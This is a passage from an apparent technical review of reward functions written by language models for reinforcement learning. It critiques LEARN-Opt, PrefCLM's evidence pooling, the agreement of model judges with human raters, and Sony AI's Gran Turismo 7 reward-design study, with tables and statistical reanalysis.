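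| Pole balancing, squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 3.40 | 5.59 | 5.02 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 8.07 | 5.30 | 5.55 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 5.42 | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The best of LEARN-Opt's ten reward functions beat the hand-designed one on four of five tasks, but the average was worse on all five, as was Eureka's. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result.

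This advice is hard to follow without a metric. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten reward functions using the same task metrics that LEARN-Opt is meant to make unnecessary. They also chose it by its scores on the four new seeds and reported those same scores, so some of its lead is probably luck. The averages are a better estimate of what a user with no metric would get from a single run of the search.

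Cardenoso and Caarls also ran LEARN-Opt with the ordinary metrics instead of the ones the model invented. Its average speed on the ant task rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation over the ten searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The averages hardly changed on the humanoid and cabinet tasks, and the average error on pole balancing increased. The model's own metrics were therefore adequate for some tasks, but on others they led to much worse results in some searches.

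Cardenoso and Caarls also tested the judge directly by counting how often the analysers picked the same winner as the ordinary metric across 150 sets of candidates. Accuracy rose with the number of analysers, though little beyond three, and fell when each analyser had to use more measurements. This check is useful, but it compares the model with a metric, not with people. It also counts picking a close second as a complete failure. Because the researchers used the results to decide how many analysers to have, a new collection of candidates would give a fairer estimate of accuracy.

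### PrefCLM: pooling many evaluation functions

A single evaluation function written by a language model may measure the wrong things, so *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines several. It typically uses ten functions, written by language models, that score short stretches of a trajectory. Even when GPT-4o writes all ten, they differ in what they measure and how they weight it. The system uses the combined scores to produce between 600 and 5,000 preference labels per task, then trains a neural-network reward on those labels.

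A majority vote would ignore how strongly each function prefers its choice. PrefCLM therefore uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. It first divides each function's two scores by their sum to get shares p₁ and p₂, then splits the function's support three ways:

undecided = 0.3 × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

support for trajectory 1 = p₁ × (1 − undecided)

support for trajectory 2 = p₂ × (1 − undecided)

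PrefCLM's combination rule multiplies the functions' support together, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose one function scores two trajectories 8 and 2, while two others each score them 4.5 and 5.5. A majority vote would pick the second trajectory, but PrefCLM picks the first, with combined support of 0.68 to 0.30, because one function scores it much higher and the other two score it only slightly lower.

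The shares make sense only for positive scores. One of the published evaluation functions, for a walking robot, subtracts 100 if the robot falls. If it scores an upright walk 2 and a fall −98, the scores sum to −96 and the shares are −0.02 for the walk and 1.02 for the fall, so the formula favours the fall. The software may rescale the scores first, but the paper does not describe this.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested different numbers of functions on a walking task, scored by the benchmark's own reward, and on a button-pressing task, scored by success rate. The table gives results at the end of training:

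| Source of the functions | Walking, combined support | Walking, majority vote | Button, combined support | Button, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1 function | 479 | – | 38% | – |
| GPT-4o, 3 functions | 719 | 598 | 37% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, 10 functions | 847 | 760 | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, 20 functions | 845 | 816 | 64% | 50% |
| Three different models | 642 | 569 | 41% | 38% |

Pooling ten functions is clearly better than relying on one, and the combination rule beats majority voting throughout. Using models from three developers (GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3) instead of one worsened the result for walking and slightly improved it for the button. A mixed panel may have more varied errors, but its weaker models can lower its quality.

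These results measure task performance, not agreement with people. On a running task, Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that PrefCLM's robot ran on both legs, while a robot trained on labels from the hand-designed reward hopped on its back leg. They call the two-legged run more natural, and most viewers would probably agree, but the researchers did not collect ratings.

The PrefCLM paper also reports a user study with a real robot arm that fed people with a spoon. Ten participants described how they wanted the robot to move and commented on its behaviour three times during training. The language models revised their evaluation functions after each round of comments. Participants then tried three policies without knowing which was which. They gave PrefCLM significantly higher satisfaction ratings than both a policy trained without their comments and one trained with a single model's evaluation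 function. This is good evidence that the whole procedure can adapt a robot to its user, but it does not show how often the evaluation functions would have agreed with the participants about a particular pair of movements.

### Comparing a judge with people

The most direct way to test a model judge is to have several people label the same videos and compare their labels with the judge's. The video pairs should come from the policies that the judge will have to assess, including difficult pairs in which both policies succeed but behave differently.

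Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose people prefer method A's video in 80 of 100 pairs. A judge that always picks A agrees with them 80% of the time without looking at the videos. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. If people pick A in 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks A has observed and expected agreement of 80%, so kappa is 0. If another judge picks A in 70% of the pairs and agrees with people on 86%, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and kappa is 0.63.

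PrefCLM's optional filter shows why the correction matters. A person labels 15 pairs of trajectories, and the system keeps an evaluation function if the cosine similarity between its labels and the person's exceeds 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the task. In the paper, a label is 0 if the first trajectory is better and 1 if the second is. If the person prefers the second trajectory in 8 of the 15 pairs, a function that always prefers the second passes with a similarity of √(8/15) ≈ 0.73. With labels of −1 and 1, its similarity would be only 0.07, and the filter would reject it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues state that the similarity can range from −1 to 1, so they may have used labels of −1 and 1 in practice.

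For ratings like those in RDA's evaluation, researchers should measure the judge's agreement with people separately for each task and among successful policies. Otherwise, the judge could appear to agree with people just because both rate failures low. The claim that RDA improves on Eureka depends on whether the judge can tell a good delivery from a bad one when the box reaches the target in both.

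A judge that guides a search must agree with people on the policies the search produces, as well as on ordinary videos. The search favors policies that the judge rates highly, and some of these will exploit the judge's mistakes. Pan and colleagues found a similar problem with flawed rewards, which usually correlated less with the true reward for fully trained policies. Researchers should therefore save policies from every round of a search and ask people to rate them without knowing which round they came from. If the judge's scores keep rising while people's ratings level off or fall, the policies have started to exploit the judge's mistakes.

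Researchers can run some checks on a model judge without a human panel. They can swap the order of two videos to see whether the model changes its answer, or include videos with known faults, such as a thrown package. They can also repeat the evaluation with a model from another developer. If RDA's lead shrank, that would suggest that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 share errors, but an unchanged lead would not rule out an error common to all such models.

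Checking RDA's main result with people would not require training more policies. The four HumanoidBench tasks, with three seeds each, provide 12 pairs of policies, and each pair has one policy from RDA and one from Eureka. Twenty viewers could each compare videos of all 12 pairs, giving 240 votes, and GPT-4.1 could judge the same videos. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* makes a similar comparison between a model judge and people for racing behaviour.

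## A case measured several ways: Gran Turismo 7

Most studies of generated rewards use one or two kinds of evidence. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a Sony AI study from November 2025, uses nearly every kind on one task: race results, an expert-designed reward, labels from people, a model judge and TAC. Gran Turismo 7 is a realistic racing simulator for the PlayStation. The language model was told to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". This requires both task success and acceptable behaviour, which can conflict because a driver can gain places by pushing other cars aside.

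### The expert's reward

The comparison is with GT Sophy, Sony AI's racing agent. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how it won a head-to-head competition against four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. A later version, Sophy 2.1, now competes against people in some of the game's custom races, according to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

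Sophy's reward function has eight terms. Two reward progress along the track and gaining on nearby opponents. The others penalise leaving the track, hitting a wall, touching another car, causing a collision, turning the wheel abruptly and changing steering direction too often.

Sportsmanship was the hard part of the reward function to write. In real and virtual racing, stewards consider context that the rules do not spell out when they decide who deserves a penalty. The game registers when two cars touch but not who was to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried to assign blame in code, but as they modelled it more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. For the final races, they penalised Sophy for every collision it was involved in, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for collisions that stewards would probably find unacceptable. Stewards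 accepted the driving this produced, although the cruder rule was further from the way they reason.

### Four rounds of search

Each search in the 2025 study lasts four rounds. GPT-4o first describes the reward's components in words, then writes them as code and chooses a weight for each. It does not receive the simulator's source code, only a commented list of the available variables, which the researchers took some trouble to name and document clearly. One round runs as follows:

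1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. The system tests them on random states and sends back any errors for repair.
2. A filter keeps the five with the highest TAC, the score for agreement between a reward function and the preference labels collected so far.
3. The system trains a policy on each of the five for 300 epochs, a fifth of the length of a full training run.
4. GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs of policies, and a Bradley-Terry model turns its choices into a ranking.
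5. One of the researchers watches the winning policy and writes comments, which GPT-4o uses in the next round.

For the judging in step 4, GPT-4.1 receives at most the first lap or the first three minutes of a race video, because a full video lasts 10 to 30 minutes. It compares the two policies in 15-second clips, using ten frames per second and the recorded data for each frame. A language model then reads all the clip descriptions and names the better policy, with no option to call a tie.

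After the fourth round, the researchers train three new policies on the final reward function for the full 1,500 epochs. A full run takes about ten days on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. If training time is proportional to the number of epochs, the 20 short runs in one search take about 40 machine-days, so repeating the search ten times required considerable machine time.

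The researchers also tested two reduced versions, ten times each. The first keeps the human comments but writes and trains only one reward function per round, which makes it essentially the Text2Reward method. The second keeps the ten candidates but replaces the human comments with a language model's summary of the policy's behaviour.

### How the researchers scored the races

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) had already used the race format for an agent that drives from camera images. The policy starts last on a grid of 20 cars and races for four laps against 19 cars driven by the game's built-in AI. In the 2025 reward study, each policy drives 100 races, and the researchers average only the middle half by performance. This makes the averages steadier, but a policy that wrecks one race in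 ten would not have its average lowered by those races, because they fall in the worst quarter, which is discarded.

The researchers use two proxies for fair driving, the total time in contact with other cars and the total time off the track. A policy that exceeds either limit ranks last, however well it finished. The researchers added the off-track measure because some policies were gaining places by taking illegal shortcuts.

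To set the limits, the researchers trained five policies on Sophy's reward and took the highest contact time and the highest off-track time among them. All five therefore pass by definition, which favours Sophy, as the researchers acknowledge. A sixth policy trained on the same reward would have a one-in-six chance of exceeding the contact limit and the same chance of exceeding the off-track limit, so between 17% and 33% of new Sophy policies would break at least one limit, depending on how often the same policy exceeds both.

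Contact time also doesn't measure blame, which stewards care about most. A brief, deliberate push that sends a rival into the wall adds less contact time than a long, harmless scrape.

### What the searches produced

In the table, a reward is valid if its final policies stayed within both limits. The last row shows the average distance to the leading car for each method's best result.

| Measure | Full method | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
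|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Better average place than Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best distance to the leader, in metres | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 | 549 |

The clearest result is that the human comments made the driving fairer. If they had no effect, a split at least as extreme as 10 against 3 would have a probability of about 0.003 (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Without the comments, one of the ten rewards still produced a driver that beat Sophy, but seven produced driving that broke the limits, although the instruction asked for sportsmanship in all three versions.

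This comparison, however, reflects more than the difference between a person and a model. The prompt instructed the model to keep its summaries objective and not to call any behaviour good or bad, whereas the person was presumably free to complain about a collision. A model allowed to criticise might have done better. The person was also one of the researchers and may have had contact and off-track time in mind while writing the comments, so an ordinary player's comments might have helped less.

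The other differences could easily be due to chance. The same test gives p = 0.47 for 10 valid rewards versus 8, and p = 0.58 for 3 wins over Sophy versus 1. The full method trains five times as many policies as the version with one reward per round, but it requires no more comments from the person. It succeeded against Sophy in 3 of 10 searches, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 11% to 60%.

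Each distance is the best result from ten searches, so a user who runs only one should expect a worse result. Even the best policy finished an average of 243 metres behind the leader, which suggests that it seldom won, although the instruction was to win. The human expert, a player with more than 25 years of experience who regularly ranks in the top 5%, finished much further back. Four laps may not be enough to pass 19 cars cleanly on this track.

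### Do people agree with the model judge?

To compare the model judge with people, the researchers picked ten rounds at random from the full searches. Each round had five trained policies, which gave ten pairs per round and 100 in total. Ten people who knew the game each labelled 20 to 30 pairs from video, without knowing which reward had produced which policy, and at least two people labelled each pair. Because the policies came from the searches themselves, the test covers the kind of driving that the judge had to assess.

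| Who is compared with the people | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Other people | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video and recorded data | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with recorded data only | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. With 100 pairs, each figure has a standard error of at least 4 percentage points, so chance could explain both the difference between the first two rows and the small gain from adding video to the data. The low score for video alone is more striking, because people also judged from video alone. GPT-4.1 apparently relied on numbers such as speed and position to follow a race that people could follow by watching. Newer models may be better at following a race from video.

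The judge's task in the search is also easier than these percentages suggest. It has to find the best of five policies, and the ranking combines ten comparisons, so one wrong choice might not change the winner. The researchers found that the judge tended to select policies that people also ranked highly.

### Is 78.5% a ceiling?

People disagree partly because they make mistakes, so a model judge that made none would agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* instead treats the agreement between people as an upper bound for the judge, which would put GPT-4.1 only about 4 points short of the best possible score.

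Suppose every pair has one correct answer and each person finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.785

This gives p ≈ 0.88. A perfect judge agrees with a person whenever that person is right, which is 88% of the time, so the ceiling is 88%. A judge that is right with probability q agrees with a person at the rate

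qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Setting this to GPT-4.1's 74.1% gives q ≈ 0.82, so on these assumptions the model is right about 82% of the time, compared with 88% for a person. It still has a lot of room to improve. It is right 78% of the time with data only and 67% with video only.

A theorem in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) provides a check that requires not full independence but only that one person is at least as likely to be right when another is right as when the other is wrong. The average person's accuracy is then at most about the square root of the agreement rate, here √0.785 ≈ 0.89. The 88% estimate is just below this limit.

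Real pairs differ in difficulty, and some may have no correct answer, for example when one driver is faster and the other is cleaner. If a share h of people prefers the first video, two people chosen at random agree with probability h² + (1 − h)². A judge that always picks the more popular video agrees with a random person with probability h or 1 − h, whichever is larger. This is higher than the agreement between two people unless everyone agrees or people are evenly split, in which case the two are equal. If everyone agreed on 57% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, people would agree with each other 78.5% of the time, and no judge could do better. The paper's upper bound is correct only in cases like this. The true ceiling is therefore between 78.5% and 88%.

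The two extremes imply different error rates for GPT-4.1. If all pairs are equally hard, it gets 18% of them wrong. If 57% are obvious and the rest are toss-ups, it gets about 8% of the obvious ones wrong, and its disagreements on the toss-ups don't matter. Two or three labels per pair are too few to tell these cases apart, but having all ten people label the same 30 pairs would help.

A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, contrary to a common belief in machine learning. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, using simulated annotators who assigned labels partly at random. A simple model trained on their labels reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, who reached only 0.16 with each other. The model did better because it always gave the more probable label,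 while the annotators sometimes gave the other one. In further simulations, a model that lacked important information could fall below the annotators' agreement. GPT-4.1 with video only may be in a similar position, since it seems to miss things in the footage that people notice.

### TAC needed more labels than a search collected

The filter in step 2 was meant to save training time by discarding poor reward functions early. To test this, the researchers pooled the 400 labels that GPT-4.1 had produced in the ten full searches. They computed TAC from random subsets of different sizes and checked how often the reward function with the higher TAC had trained the policy that GPT-4.1 preferred. TAC predicted the preferred policy clearly better than chance only when the subsets had about 100 labels or more.

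A single search collected ten labels in each of four rounds. The filter could use only labels from earlier rounds, so it had none in the first round and 10, 20 and 30 in the next three. The researchers conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results. In effect, the search wrote ten reward functions and trained five of them more or less at random.

Even 100 labels may be optimistic, because the 400 test labels include the ones used to compute TAC. Suppose reward A trained policy A, reward B trained policy B, and GPT-4.1 preferred policy A. Each policy was trained to score highly on its own reward, so each reward probably ranks its own policy first. Including this label then raises A's TAC and lowers B's, which helps TAC predict the same label. A filter in a real search can't use labels of the new policies, because those policies do not exist yet. A fairer test would compute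 TAC from the labels of some searches and predict the preferences in others.

GPT-4.1 produced all of these labels, so the test measures whether TAC can predict GPT-4.1's preferences. If the model is wrong about 18% of the time, predicting people's preferences would probably be harder.

### Rewards unlike Sophy's can still work

The researchers also measured how closely each generated reward resembled Sophy's. They recorded laps by one policy at many stages of its training, computed both rewards on those laps, and used the correlation between them as the measure of similarity. This similarity had a correlation of −0.18 with the finishing place of the policy trained on each generated reward. First place counts as 0 and last as 19, so policies trained on rewards closer to Sophy's tended to finish slightly better, but similarity explains only about 3% of the variation in finishing place.

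The researchers take the weak correlation as a sign that expert rewards are not necessarily optimal, but the three searches that beat Sophy are better evidence for that claim. The step-by-step correlation could also be weak even if the two rewards have the same objective. Potential-based shaping, for example, can change the reward at each step without changing which policies are optimal.

The generated rewards had components similar to Sophy's. All 200 rewards examined had terms for collisions, track limits and forward progress, and 91% had one for smooth driving. About 55% also rewarded staying near the centre of the track, which seems a poor idea for racing because drivers normally use the full width of the road to take corners faster.

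The weights varied more. When the researchers adjusted only the weights of the generated rewards to match their best one, the average correlation with it on recorded laps rose to almost 1. They then retrained policies on the adjusted versions of two poor rewards. One policy improved, but the other drove less fairly. It finished in better places but collided more, even though its reward was now almost perfectly correlated with the best one.

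In a later Sony AI experiment, Muslimani and colleagues changed only the weight on progress, using preferences computed from lap times on another track. Their Soft-TAC method raised the weight from 1 to 7, and the average lap time over 552 cars fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. These were solo laps, so the experiment did not measure conduct towards other drivers. The result suggests that the expert's reward with tuned weights would be a strong baseline for rewards written by language models.

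### One track, one car and one game

All the races in the 2025 reward study took place on one track, Lake Maggiore, with one car, a Mercedes-AMG GT3. One success in this setting shows that a language model can write a reward that competes with a carefully developed expert one, but it isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen with a front-wheel-drive car on a narrow street circuit, or in another game.

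The narrow test may also favour the generated rewards. The search selected them for this car and track, so they may be overfitted to Lake Maggiore, whereas experts have used much the same reward in many settings. Lee, Seno and colleagues used one set of weights for three combinations of car and track. Researchers could check for overfitting without another search by training one policy with each of the ten final rewards on a second track, which would take about 100 machine-days. They would also need to train a policy with Sophy's reward on that track.

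The 2025 study also did not race its policies against people. Wurman and colleagues found that Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the built-in AI. They also point out that people may brake a fraction of a second earlier than an agent expects, so a policy that avoids contact with 19 computer-controlled cars might still hit a human driver. No stewards assessed the sportsmanship of the final policies, although the 2025 study's researchers note that human experts usually do this for agents meant for release. The evidence for fair driving is therefore that these policies touched other cars and left the track no more than the worst of five Sophy policies did.

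Ma, Seno and colleagues (2025) also tried racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible, two tasks that nobody had attempted with reinforcement learning in this game. Videos on the project's website show the resulting policies. The people who evaluated the driving judged that one search was enough for each task, but the researchers say they cannot tell how close to optimal the driving is. There is no expert reward or champion to compare it with, and they report no ratings. These tasks are closer to the intended use of such a system than the race against Sophy is, since a team that already has a good expert reward has less need of a generated one.
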